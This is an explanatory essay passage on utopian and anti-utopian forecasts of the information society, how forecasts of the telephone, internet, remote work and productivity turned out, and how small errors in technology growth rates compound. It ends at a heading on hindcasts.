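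### Why Kling defended speculation

Despite these faults, Kling called both genres important and legitimate. Governments and companies have to decide what to fund and regulate before a technology is in wide use, so someone has to think about consequences that nobody can observe yet. Social realists are not much help because they stay so close to the present.

Utopian and anti-utopian writers explore what a technology makes possible, and Kling thought readers go wrong when they mistake the possible for the typical. Jet planes allow a family to eat dinner in a different time zone every night, but hardly any family does. Kling also thought that hope can give people a sense of direction or lead them to deny serious problems, and that fear can correct the optimists or persuade everyone that acting is pointless. He did not think averaging the two views would give a realistic picture, since life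 is more than a balance between romance and tragedy.

Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and researcher, accepted most of this but wanted another genre. Clarke (1997) points out in *Instrumentalist Futurism* that technologies nobody has invented yet cannot be observed. He proposed that one author should work through both the hopeful and the fearful version of a future, present neither as likely, and then recommend what to do. He acknowledged that several of his own papers on surveillance were strongly anti-utopian in tone, but he had ended each with ways to control or resist the technology. If one writer can cover both the hopes and the fears, as Berkeley had in 1949, then speculation does not force anyone to take a side, and something else must have made taking one attractive.

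Kling suggested some reasons why the optimistic camp was so much larger. He expected utopian writing to dominate the 1990s because most authors would either promote a particular technology or ally themselves with people who did. University departments and funding agencies also needed to justify large budgets for computing research. Utopian stories were simpler and more exciting than the more reliable genres. He found it ironic that so many scientists and engineers preferred utopian writing when it was less scientific.

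### A break with the past, or more of the same?

The British researcher Ian Miles added another question to the one about hope and fear: does the information society break with industrial society or continue it? Combining the two questions gives four positions, so writers who share a mood can still disagree about how much is changing. Among the pessimists, Barbrook's *Imaginary futures* describes the philosopher Jean Baudrillard as denouncing a new form of domination through the hypnotic power of images, while Schiller complained that the domination was old. Among the optimists, Masuda expected a new kind of economy, while many of the economists in Mansell's review treat computers as the latest in a line of widely useful inventions that includes the steam engine and electricity.

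| | The information society is a break | The information society is a continuation |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic** | Masuda: shared information replaces buying and selling. | Many economists: computers raise output, as steam and electricity did. |
| **Concerned** | Baudrillard: electronic images control people in a new way. | Schiller: the owners of capital keep their power through new industries. |

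Miles looked for a synthesis of these positions and called it structuralist. Because societies have different institutions and contain many groups with different interests, he expected the same technology to produce different results in different places, making many information societies possible. Mansell reports that Miles and his colleague Jonathan Gershuny looked at the economic evidence in 1986 and concluded that even if information was becoming more important, the growth was in very diverse service industries. They wanted the public to debate alternative designs and the unequal distribution of information before anyone installed the new systems.

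The structuralist view avoids Kling's fourth fault, but it is hard to prove wrong, because almost any result fits a forecast that many outcomes are possible. Such a forecast becomes useful once someone specifies which conditions lead to which outcome. One might predict, for example, that word processors will relieve typists of dull work in offices with a strong union, and that employers will use the machines to count keystrokes in offices without one. Comparing the two kinds of office would test this prediction.

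Which camp a forecaster falls into can depend heavily on the labels used. In 1990, the communication scholar Majid Tehranian distinguished technophilia, technophobia, technoneutralism and technostructuralism, according to *Different views on the "Information Society"*, a set of notes from the University of Helsinki. The notes list Toffler, Masuda and Bell under technophilia, and Schiller and Ellul under technophobia. But Schiller objected mainly to the owners of the technology, so he would fit at least as well under technostructuralism, which treats technology as both a product and a part of society.

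Castells is even harder to place in either camp. He wrote at length about people whom the dominant networks exclude, yet Barbrook calls his multi-volume work a celebration of the new order. Readers therefore created some of the division by sorting complicated books into one camp or the other.

### Temperament, politics and the mood of the time

Rick Sutcliffe, who wrote the Arjay Books textbook, suggested that the future people expect may depend more on their personality than on any analysis of trends. He offered no data for this. Testing it would require an independent measure of the forecasters' personalities, or at least a check on whether those who were optimistic about computers were also optimistic about unrelated things such as the risk of nuclear war. The theory has trouble explaining Toffler's change of emphasis between *Future Shock* and *The Third Wave*, since his personality is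 unlikely to have changed as much.

Sutcliffe's own example of an optimist suggests another explanation, which is that forecasters chose different trends to extrapolate. G. Harry Stine, an American futurist, was sure that humanity would never run out of energy because people had found a new source each time supplies looked short. He extrapolated the record of solving shortages, while those who predicted a shortage extrapolated the use of known fuels. Two people with identical temperaments could reach opposite conclusions if they chose different trends. Similarly, a writer who starts from falling computer prices will probably be more hopeful than one who starts from a century of employers splitting up skilled jobs.

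Politics had some influence on whether forecasts were optimistic or pessimistic. *Wild but wired*, Oakes's thesis on computers in rural Scotland, places most theorists of post-industrial society towards the centre-right and describes their outlook as usually utopian. Their Marxist critics saw computers as a way to remove skill from work and extend managers' control beyond the factory floor. But political position did not always predict outlook. Oakes also discusses post-Fordism, a theory associated with the left, which held that flexible production in smaller batches was replacing Henry Ford's style of mass production. Some of its supporters were hopeful, and one saw a return to humane craft work in the small firms of north-eastern Italy.

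The public mood might also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Oakes writes that post-industrial theory lost its audience towards the end of the 1970s, when books such as *The Limits to Growth* had made people pessimistic. Haigh, however, identifies the late 1970s and early 1980s as one of three peaks of enthusiasm for computers, along with the 1950s and the 1990s. Even if historians agreed on the dates, the public mood could hardly explain why Stonier and Burnham published such different books in the same year.

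The 2021 article *The Image of the Information Society in Culture* offers a related explanation based on timing. While the information society was still an expectation, philosophers and sociologists emphasised its technology and were optimistic. After about three decades of living with it, they talked more about internet addiction, stress and pollution by useless information. This may well describe a shift in average opinion, but disappointment with daily use cannot explain the pessimism of Ellul and Braverman, who published their warnings before almost anyone had a computer at home.

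### Who gains from a vision of the future?

Some forecasters stood to profit if people believed them. Haigh describes W. B. Worthington, a business systems specialist at Hughes Aircraft. In 1953, when no American company had yet used a computer for administration, Worthington told a meeting of his colleagues that computers would change business far more than printing had. He warned that the first firm in each industry to use them would "run rings around his competition", and that most companies therefore had to start at once. He soon left his job to sell advice on the electronic future as a consultant.

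Negroponte is a more famous example. In *Being Digital* he imagined cuff links that would communicate with each other through low-orbit satellites. At the time he was on the board of Motorola, which was putting billions of dollars into a network of such satellites.

Governments also had an interest in promoting information technology. In *The mis-information society*, Robins and Webster (1983) complained about the vast sums spent in Britain on the I.T. '82 publicity campaign, which urged the public to seize a once-in-a-century chance to create wealth.

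These cases show that some forecasters had a motive, but not that the motive caused their forecasts. Negroponte may have joined Motorola's board because he already believed in satellites, and Worthington may have become a consultant because he was sincerely convinced. Financial interests also explain the optimists better than the pessimists. A few critics sold many books, but nobody stood to make billions from Weizenbaum's warnings. The theory fits Kling's observation that utopian works were much more common, but it does not explain why anyone wrote the pessimistic ones.

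Visions can also help bring a technology into use, whether or not their authors profit. In the 1950s, hundreds of companies rushed to buy computers before anyone had established that the machines would be profitable. Haigh argues that they did so because managers, manufacturers and business journals shared a picture of the future, which itself helped computers spread. The sociologist Patrice Flichy called such pictures *imaginaires* and documented their importance to the internet in the 1990s.

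The historian Gabrielle Hecht calls this kind of language "rupture talk". She studied France in the 1950s, when the French badly wanted a fresh start and were pouring engineering talent into nuclear technology. Its users promise that a technology is powerful enough to free people from history. As Haigh points out, this promise is useful in an argument. If someone observes that earlier inventions spread slowly and unevenly, the answer is that the past no longer applies. Pessimists can use rupture talk too. Haigh dislikes the common phrase "the impact of computers" because it makes technology sound like an asteroid heading for dinosaurs, who can prepare for it but can't stop it.

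Barbrook, a British critic of the internet industry, goes further and treats prophecies of the information society as ideology. He traces them to Cold War America and the 1964 New York World's Fair, which promised visitors thinking machines and an age of plenty. Forty years later, he writes, politicians and experts were still saying that much the same future was a couple of decades away. In his view, the promise survives because people judge each new product by what a later version might do, so if it disappoints, they can look forward to the next one.

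The repetition is real, but sincere forecasters who underestimate how long things take would also make the same forecast again and again. A repeated forecast can also come true. Barbrook himself quotes a European commissioner who announced in 2005 that web television and films on mobile phones, which experts had discussed for years, had finally become reality. His argument explains why failed dates did so little damage to the vision better than it explains why individual authors believed in it.

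### Two literatures that rarely met

Mansell's review of works in English from the late 1940s to 2008 found a mainstream vision, in which investment in technology leads to growth, and a large critical literature. The two seldom cited each other, so whatever first divided the writers, they had few chances to correct one another. Mansell gives no citation counts, so it is hard to tell how wide the gap was, but she also found few signs of ideas crossing it in policy documents. Some documents prescribed how a country could become an information society, and others attacked the idea.

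She attributes part of this to differences between academic disciplines. Economists had the most influence on policy, though often indirectly, and their models deal with productivity and growth but don't really account for power. If a village has no internet access, most economists would expect the problem to shrink as the technology spreads. A sociologist might expect the village to stay at a disadvantage even after it is connected, because companies elsewhere still own the networks and decide what to build. Both can be right, since the economists are forecasting access and the sociologist is forecasting influence. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists was of this kind, and more data on the spread of computers could not have resolved it.

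Mansell sympathises with the critics but also blames them for often failing to convince anyone who did not already agree. She calls the polarisation unhelpful and would prefer people to say openly which values they want an information society to serve. Policymakers might still have ignored better arguments, because critics often threatened the interests of established firms.

### Does the split persist?

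Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) suggest that forecasts vary with who makes them, although the answers also depend heavily on the options people are given. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. Asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, 47 per cent of the experts and 11 per cent of the public were "more excited than concerned". The gap fits the theory that people's interests shape their forecasts, but the experts may also know more, or hopeful people may be more likely to enter the field. When Pew asked the public about daily life again in June 2025, 50 per cent were more concerned, 10 per cent were more excited and 38 per cent felt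 both equally. Elon University's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) asked about 300 technology experts, who were not a random sample, how AI would change the experience of being human over the next decade, and offered a similar middle option. Half chose it, expecting change for better and worse in fairly equal measure, while 16 per cent expected change mostly for the better and 23 per cent mostly for the worse.

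## What happened to these forecasts once the technology arrived?

Long before anyone forecast an information society, people made much the same predictions about the telephone. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, collected 186 of them, spanning 65 years, for his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*. Some people expected the telephone to strengthen democracy, let workers leave the cities, make work more flexible and bring about world peace. Others expected it to help criminals and ruin the art of writing. Elon University summarises these hopes and fears and notes that they match later predictions about the internet almost exactly.

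Some forecasters predicted a technology correctly but were wrong about its effects. In 1891 John J. Carty, an engineer at AT&T, suggested that people might one day telephone each other without wires. He also expected a world telephone system that would require a common language and join all the people of the earth "into one brotherhood". Engineers built the system, but wars continued. Carty's error was fairly typical. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that Americans' predictions of the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions of the technology itself.

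The telephone had some opposing effects. It let people share confidences without putting them in writing, but operators could listen in, and so could neighbours on a shared line. It helped businesses leave the city centre, but it also made skyscrapers more practical, because a firm on the twentieth floor no longer needed messengers going up and down all day.

Pool thought the best forecasters had considered the technology and the market together. Sir William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, at least considered the market. In 1878 he argued that Americans needed telephones because they were short of servants, while Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. He was right to ask what the telephone would replace and how much that cost, but he wrongly assumed that errand boys would stay cheap and telephones expensive. People now quote his argument as a famous blunder.

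### What 244 forecasts of the internet were about

In *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), Book and Frontani of Elon University applied Pool's method to the internet with help from their students. They collected 244 predictions made between 1993, when the first consumer-friendly web browser appeared, and 1995, when they considered the American internet mature. For each prediction they recorded who made it, its field and its type. Pool's types are forecasts of how people will use a technology, forecasts of how society will change, and forecasts that combine the two. Negroponte's prediction that people would send software agents to gather news and compile a personal newspaper, for example, is a forecast of use.

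The predictions fell into nine themes, including the economy, privacy, schools and the professions. The largest group was general claims about the internet's effect on society. Most of Pool's telephone forecasts involved economics, whereas the internet forecasters wrote more about the free exchange of ideas.

The choice of sources probably made the forecasts look more hopeful than informed opinion was. Book and Frontani relied mainly on *The New York Times* and *Wired*, along with other newspapers, magazines such as *Time* and *Newsweek*, and Negroponte's *Being Digital*. *Wired* often hired experts to write about other experts, and frequently about themselves. Most of the forecasters had a stake in the internet, while the doubts came mainly from reporters. A school librarian who expected trouble had little chance of being included. The collection is still a reasonable record of what American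 readers were told at the time. That was part of its purpose, since Book and Frontani believed that published visions influence what inventors build.

Most of the forecasts were too vague to measure, but a few included numbers. Vinton Cerf, an engineer who helped to design the internet, predicted in 1994 that it would have 300 million users by the end of the decade. Negroponte guessed a billion by 2000. The internet had around 400 million users in 2000 and reached a billion in about 2005. Dave Chalk, an industry expert, expected 5 per cent of retail purchases to take place online by the end of the decade. According to the US Census Bureau, the American share was only about 1 per cent in 2000 and reached 5 per cent around 2012, more than ten years later than Chalk expected.

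The doubters did not do much better. One *Newsweek* essayist insisted that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and no computer network would change the way government works. Book and Frontani say without qualification that such journalists were wrong, which is a little harsh, because the same essayist also denied that a CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, and that has held up well. He also said that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. That may well have been true in 1995, but he was treating the current size of a fast-growing market as a forecast.

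### Four scenarios, fifteen years later

In 1999 Paul Gray and Anat Hovav published four scenarios for the future of information technology, including a utopian and a dystopian one that drew on Kling's work. They listed nearly thirty variables, such as the cost of storage and the level of privacy, and gave the expected value of each under every scenario. In *Using scenarios to understand the frontiers of IS*, Hovav (2014) checked these expectations against what had happened, mostly for the utopian scenario.

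The technical variables mostly turned out as expected. Storage was getting much cheaper, online commerce was widespread, and the number of transistors on a chip was still doubling regularly, in line with Moore's law. Hovav also counts as correct a prediction that keyboards would become obsolete except for heavy data entry. This is generous, since people still type on their phone screens.

Several of the technical forecasts failed for political or commercial reasons. Secure electronic cash had not replaced credit cards, and Hovav later concluded that this had always been a question of policy. She and Gray had expected international agencies to set software standards, but companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft set most of them, which is consistent with Schiller's worry about concentrated ownership.

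The social variables were much harder to predict. Computer literacy had not become universal by 2010, and the United States had not followed Europe's privacy laws. The scenarios, even the dystopian one, left out social networks and the addiction, bullying and digital surveillance that came with them. Hovav suggests that she and Gray did badly here because they were technologists and not sociologists, or perhaps because "humans are more fickle than computers". The scenarios had assumed that there would be no economic or energy crisis. Both occurred, but she thinks neither did much to change the direction of technology.

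Hovav was assessing her own work, and a broad variable such as globalisation is easy to count as a success. But she had as much reason to be generous about the social variables as about the technical ones, so generosity can't easily explain why the technical ones did better.

### Did work move into the home?

For forty years, Toffler's electronic cottage looked like a failed forecast. The consultant who had told Toffler that working from home would be widespread by the 1990s was wrong. According to the Census Bureau, 2.3 per cent of American workers worked mainly at home in 1980, when *The Third Wave* appeared, 3.3 per cent in 2000 and 5.7 per cent in 2019.

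Toffler's cost argument depended on petrol staying expensive, but its price fell sharply in the mid-1980s. This seems to be a good example of what Luu, who has assessed the predictions of several futurists, calls Toffler's "incredible knack" for predicting that a trend would continue just when it was about to stop.

But the price of petrol can't be the whole explanation. By Hovav's figures, the cost of fuel rose by 250 per cent between 1999 and early 2014, while home internet connections became fast and fairly cheap. Both costs moved as Toffler had predicted, yet the share of Americans working mainly at home rose only to about 4.5 per cent by 2014. The obstacles were more likely the ones Toffler had listed but expected changing costs to overcome, such as suspicious bosses. An employee also had little reason to be the first to stay at home if everyone else still met in the office.

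The covid-19 pandemic forced employers to try remote work. The share of American workers who worked mainly at home rose to 17.9 per cent in 2021 and was still 13.8 per cent in 2023. These figures leave out most people who split their week between home and office. Surveys by the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, which include them, suggest that Americans have done roughly a quarter of their paid working days at home in recent years, up from about 7 per cent in 2019.

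Toffler's estimate that 35 to 50 per cent of the workforce could work from home now looks surprisingly accurate. In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman examined the tasks involved in each American occupation and put the figure at 37 per cent. However, Toffler expected the change decades too early and was mostly wrong about its cause.

The pessimists were also partly right. Those 37 per cent of jobs accounted for 46 per cent of all wages, so the people who can avoid the commute tend to be those who were already better paid. Mowshowitz had feared that employers would use computers to monitor office workers, and some now use software to record what their staff do on their computers at home. But many professionals gained more control over their day, which he did not expect.

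### Did everyone get access?

The optimists were broadly right that access would spread. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, now use the internet. That is about 200 million more than in 2025, but 2 billion people remain offline.

Negroponte expected the main gap to be between young and old. Worldwide, 86 per cent of people aged 15 to 24 use the internet, compared with 74 per cent of everyone else, a gap of 12 percentage points. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people are online, compared with 32 per cent in low-income ones, a gap about five times as large. The comparison is slightly unfair to Negroponte, who was thinking mainly of Americans. In a country where nearly everyone is online, rich and poor can't differ much in whether they use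 the internet at all.

Michael Dertouzos, an MIT computer scientist and one of the forecasters in Elon's collection, warned that the gap between rich and poor countries would widen if left to itself. Whether he was right depends on the period considered. Almost nobody was online in 1993, so there was hardly any gap in internet use. It grew as rich countries connected, and it can only shrink now that those countries are almost fully connected. ITU reports that the gap between urban and rural areas has already narrowed, although 82 per cent of urban residents are online and only 63 per cent of rural ones.

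At least seven in eight people who are offline must live within reach of a mobile network good enough for basic internet use, since about 97 per cent of the world's population is covered by 3G or better. Many can't afford to use it. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1 per cent of average income per person, about three times the 2 per cent that is widely considered affordable. Only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. Others lack the skills, or may not see anything online that they want.

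Castells thought that inequality would persist even among people who were connected, and the traffic data fit this. The average mobile broadband subscription in a high-income country uses 20 gigabytes a month, about six times as much as in a low-income country. But traffic is a poor measure of influence, because someone who watches films all evening uses far more data than someone organising a strike by text message. ITU's figures are good evidence of who is online, but much weaker evidence of who has gained power from it.

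### Did the internet spread political freedom?

Evans predicted that cheap computers would weaken autocracies in the 1980s and 1990s by letting ordinary people communicate with each other. Many autocracies did fall in those decades, including the Soviet Union. But very few of their citizens had a computer at home, so Evans was right about the outcome even though the cause he predicted had barely begun to operate.

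Once billions of people could communicate online, political freedom started to decline. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, scores countries on their laws, censorship and treatment of internet users. Its report *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) says that internet freedom has fallen worldwide for 16 years in a row. Its report *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) says that freedom in general declined in 2025 for the twentieth consecutive year.

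Toffler argued that thousands of separate devices would be harder for a government to control than the old mass media. But the devices' messages pass through a small number of companies, which governments can control. In Russia, Vladimir Putin has tightened his hold on internet providers so that approved websites keep working when the authorities shut down the rest. Iran imposed the longest nationwide shutdown Freedom House has recorded in its report series, and reorganised its internet so that only a privileged few could reach global platforms.

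The optimists were right that people would use the internet to organise. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) notes that pro-democracy movements in Hungary, Kenya, Iran and several other countries have mobilised with digital tools, though governments often responded with violence. Bangladesh has made the largest gains in internet freedom for two years running and has had its first year in a decade without an internet shutdown. Digital tools may have helped the uprising that removed its prime minister in 2024, but these gains came after the change of government.

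Burnham's fear of the computer state has held up better than most forecasts from the 1980s. Only 9.1 per cent of internet users live in countries that Freedom House considers free online. The United States is still one of them, but its score is 73 out of 100, and a four-point drop would make it "partly free". The score is that low partly because federal authorities have conducted mass surveillance of online activists. Measures with popular aims can also lead to surveillance. Since Australia banned under-16s from social media in December 2025, many countries have adopted laws that require websites to check their users' ages. Freedom House warns that repressive governments can use these checks to track what people do online.

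None of this proves that the internet made countries less free. Governments may have become more repressive for other reasons, and some might have been even more repressive without the internet. The scores also depend on judgement. After the American government cut funding, Freedom House had to rely on summaries written by its own staff and could consult independent experts on only some countries. A small change in one country's latest score may therefore mean little, but a decline that has lasted 16 years is harder to dismiss.

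### Did computers make economies more productive?

The optimists' forecasts of abundance depended on computers raising productivity, the amount people produce in an hour of work. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The problem seemed to remain eleven years later. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, objected to talk of a "new economy" by pointing out that productivity in most developed countries had risen less in the 25 years or so after 1970 than in the 25 years before.

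The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared computers with electric motors. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories in 1899 and did not supply half of it until around 1920.

The delay had a lot to do with how factories worked. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran along the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in cheaper, single-storey buildings. But this often meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to tear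 down one that still worked. David thought offices would similarly need years to reorganise around computers.

He was at least partly right. American productivity had grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since the early 1970s, but from 1995 it grew by nearly 3 per cent a year for about a decade. Most economists attribute much of the increase to information technology. Kay was complaining about weak productivity three years into this boom, when it was still hard to tell from an ordinary upturn in the business cycle. Growth then fell back to about 1.5 per cent a year until 2019, and has since been around 2 per cent. That is still slower than in the 25 years after the Second World War, when very few people had computers.

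People can use the comparison with electricity to excuse any disappointment. If the gains haven't appeared after twenty years, they can always say that factories took forty. David's argument would be easier to test if it included a date by which the gains had to appear. Official statistics also miss some of what people gain from free services such as online maps, although economists disagree about how much this matters.

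Computers have made people richer, but far less than Stonier hoped. They have not ended scarcity or caused the lasting mass unemployment that many people feared. Machlup's forecast that machines would favour skilled workers was more accurate. In the United States, the pay gap between graduates and everyone else widened considerably after about 1980.

### From a working machine to a changed society

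Both camps correctly expected computing and communication to get much cheaper, but the effects on society depended on more than price. A new machine has the social effects forecast for it only if engineers make it work, its price falls far enough, people adopt it and use it as the forecaster imagined, and that use has the predicted effect.

ISDN, a kind of digital telephone line, worked well enough, but its sales fell short of predictions. Bradner (1997) blamed the "perfection of incompetence" in telephone companies' pricing departments. He also wrote that forecasters had spent five years predicting that the market for ATM, a networking technology, would reach nearly $10 billion within the next five years.

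Videotex, which brought pages of information to a home screen over the telephone line, failed to win wide adoption in the United States. *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world*, from the Pew Research Center, credits the experts behind a 1982 forecast of videotex with foresight. But American companies that sold it in the 1980s lost a great deal of money because they struggled to find services that people thought were worth paying for. France used much the same technology, but its state telephone company gave away the terminals, and millions of households used them.

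Even when people adopt a technology and use it as expected, the predicted effect may not follow. James Cappio, another of Elon's forecasters, predicted in *Wired* that once everybody could make art and distribute it to the whole planet, the need for an entertainment industry would disappear. Today almost anyone with a phone can publish a song or a film, but the industry survives, partly because people still want help finding something good to watch.

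Suppose that someone in 1980 divided the forecast of the electronic cottage into five steps and thought each was 80 per cent likely if the previous steps had happened. By her estimates, the chance of all five happening would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent.

| Step | What has to happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Computers can handle office work over a telephone line. | 80% |
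| **Price** | Moving the work becomes cheaper than commuting. | 64% |
| **Adoption** | Employers and households get the equipment. | 51% |
| **Use** | Employers let their staff work from home. | 41% |
| **Social effect** | Local clubs, restaurants and churches flourish. | 33% |

Each step seems safe, yet the whole forecast has only about a one in three chance of coming true. For the whole forecast to be 80 per cent likely, each step would have to be about 96 per cent likely. Kling criticised writers who treated effects as certain. Their approach amounts to giving the last step a probability of 100 per cent, which on these numbers raises the likelihood of the whole forecast to only 41 per cent.

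The best available forecast can still be more likely to be wrong than right. In *What Next?*, Etheredge (1997) recalls Pool's example of an analyst who faces three possible outcomes with chances of 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The analyst should predict the third, but he should also predict that he will be wrong, because there is a 60 per cent chance that one of the others will happen.

The 33 per cent is the chance that events follow this particular route, but the same outcome can come about in another way. Millions of people did eventually work from home, but only after a pandemic, which was not part of Toffler's argument. An outcome is therefore somewhat more likely than the sequence of events a forecaster expects to lead to it.

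In practice, the steps are also not equally likely. For computers, the early steps were probably more than 80 per cent likely and the later ones less. If the chances were 95, 95, 90, 60 and 40 per cent, the whole forecast would be about 19 per cent likely. Even if the forecaster knew for certain that the first three steps would happen, and so knew everything about future computers, their prices and their sales, the figure would rise only to 24 per cent.

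## How does a small error in a technology trend grow over decades?

Optimists and pessimists both expected computing to get much cheaper, and it did. But "much cheaper" covers an enormous range, because small differences in the yearly rate of decline compound over decades. Suppose that in 1980 one forecaster expected a computer of a given power to cost a hundredth as much by 2000, and another expected it to cost a ten-thousandth as much. Their predicted prices for 2000 would differ by a factor of 100, though the first forecast implies that prices fall by 21 per cent a year and the second by 37 per cent.

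### Fitting Moore's law and extending it

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is growth of about 41 per cent a year. Most people use "Moore's law" to mean this second version, which is a trend in the data rather than a law of physics.

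Forecasters usually fit such a trend by taking logarithms. A number that keeps doubling makes a steeper and steeper curve on an ordinary graph, but its logarithm rises by the same amount with each doubling, so the points lie close to a straight line. The slope of the line gives the growth rate, and forecasters extend the trend by continuing the line past the last point.

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its 486 of 1989 had about 1.2 million, which is growth of 41.6 per cent a year. Someone who extended this rate to 2022 would have predicted a chip with 115 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor announced that year, has 80 billion. This is impressive for a forecast 33 years ahead, but the H100 is a much bigger and more expensive chip than the 486, so the comparison makes the trend look more accurate than it was. Actual growth between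 the 486 and the H100 was 40.0 per cent a year, so an error of 1.6 percentage points in the rate made the forecast 44 per cent too high.

The forecasts of an information society depended more on the price of computing than on the number of transistors. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for dozens of products and found that many follow a version of Moore's law, with costs falling exponentially but at very different rates. In their data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 per cent a year for 38 years, to roughly one hundred-millionth of its original level. The cost of memory chips fell by 36 per cent a year, and the cost of many industrial chemicals by less than 10 per cent.

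### When the rate is slightly wrong

Suppose the power of a technology grows by 35 per cent a year, but a forecaster believes the rate is 40 per cent. Each year her forecast grows by a factor of 1.40 and the true value by a factor of 1.35, so the ratio of forecast to true value grows by about 3.7 per cent a year (1.40 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 1.037), and this error compounds just as the technology's growth does.

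| Years ahead | True growth (35% a year) | Forecast growth (40% a year) | Forecast is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20-fold | 29-fold | 1.4 times |
| 30 | 8,100-fold | 24,000-fold | 3 times |
| 50 | 3.3 million-fold | 20 million-fold | 6 times |

An error of five percentage points is not unusually large. If Moore had kept his original rate of doubling every year in 1975 and extended it for thirty years, he would have predicted about a billionfold increase by 2005. Doubling every two years gives a 33,000-fold increase, so the first forecast would have been about 33,000 times as high as the second.

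The error looks smaller when measured in years instead of in the amount of improvement. The forecaster in the table expects a 20 million-fold improvement after 50 years. At the true rate, that improvement takes 56 years, so the forecast is only six years early, even though its figure for year 50 is six times too high.

When a trend is slow, a small error in its growth rate can make the predicted date wrong by decades. During America's computer boom, productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent a year. If that rate continued for fifty years, output per hour would more than quadruple. At the 1.5 per cent a year that followed the boom, it would only double in that time and would take almost a century to quadruple. Forecasts of abundance depend on slow trends like this one, so a forecaster could get the price of computers nearly right and still be wrong by decades about when prosperity will arrive.

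### A fixed line or a random walk?

Prices don't fall by exactly the average amount every year, so a forecaster has to decide what an unusual year means for later prices. If a component costs $100 and its price has been falling by 10 per cent a year, it should cost $90 next year. If a factory fire keeps the price at $99 instead, the forecaster has to decide what price to expect the year after.

If the trend is a fixed line, the shock is temporary and the price will return to $81, where it would have been without the fire. But the price might resume its fall from $99 and reach about $89. In that case it follows a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average step (the drift) plus a random shock, and every shock carries forward into later years.

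With *y* for the logarithm of the cost in a given year and μ for the drift, the two models are:

Fixed line: *y*(year *t*) = *y*(year 0) + μ*t* + this year's shock

Random walk: *y*(year *t*) = *y*(year *t* − 1) + μ + this year's shock

The choice between a fixed trend line and a random walk matters a great deal at long horizons. If prices typically stray about 15 per cent from a fixed line, and the forecaster knows the line exactly, her margin of error is the same fifty years ahead as it is for next year. With a random walk, the shocks accumulate, so the margin keeps widening even if she knows the drift exactly.

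Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk mainly because it gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons. Standard statistical tests were inconclusive because many of their records covered only 15 or 20 years. Real technologies probably face both temporary and lasting setbacks. For example, a factory can reopen after a fire, but a company that cancels a research programme may never recover the lost time.

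### Where the error comes from

The random walk leads to a fairly simple formula for how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Let *T* be the horizon in years and *m* the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The forecaster starts from today's value and adds *T* times her estimate of the drift. The actual outcome is today's value, plus *T* times the true drift, plus all the shocks that occur along the way. Subtracting one from the other gives:

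Error = *T* × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of *T* future shocks

The error has two sources, a misjudged rate and accumulated shocks. Statisticians combine them using the variance, which is the average squared error, because the variances of independent errors add up. Here *K*² is the variance of one year's shock.

The *T* future shocks have a total variance of *K*²*T*. The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance, so four years of shocks typically add up to only twice as much as one year's, because good and bad years partly cancel out.

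The forecaster can also misjudge the rate, because she estimates the drift by averaging *m* past changes, each of which contained a shock. Averaging reduces the variance of her estimate to *K*²/*m*. But she then multiplies the estimate by *T*, which multiplies the variance by *T*², making it *K*²*T*²/*m*. The yearly errors do not cancel, because a rate that is too high pushes the forecast in the same direction every year.

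Past shocks caused the first error and future shocks will cause the second, so they are independent, and one can add them:

Variance of the error = *K*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*)

The misjudged rate contributes *T*/*m* times as much variance as the shocks do, so it becomes the larger source of error once the forecast horizon *T* is longer than the record *m*. With ten years of data, the two contribute equally to a forecast ten years ahead, but at thirty years the misjudged rate contributes three times as much.

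Most of the early forecasters were in this position. In 1980, Toffler cited fifteen years of improvement in computers. If he had used that record to forecast to 2000, misjudging the rate of improvement would have accounted for about 57 per cent of the variance in the forecast error. Waiting a few more years for data would have improved the forecast more than measuring existing prices more carefully.

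Averaging the yearly changes gives the slope of a straight line from the first point to the last, because the values in between cancel out. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the starting year, as Machlup found with television.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same short record. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's *t* distribution, which resembles the bell curve but assigns a higher probability to large errors. The correction is large with five past changes but very small with thirty.

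### How the formula did in 6,391 hindcasts

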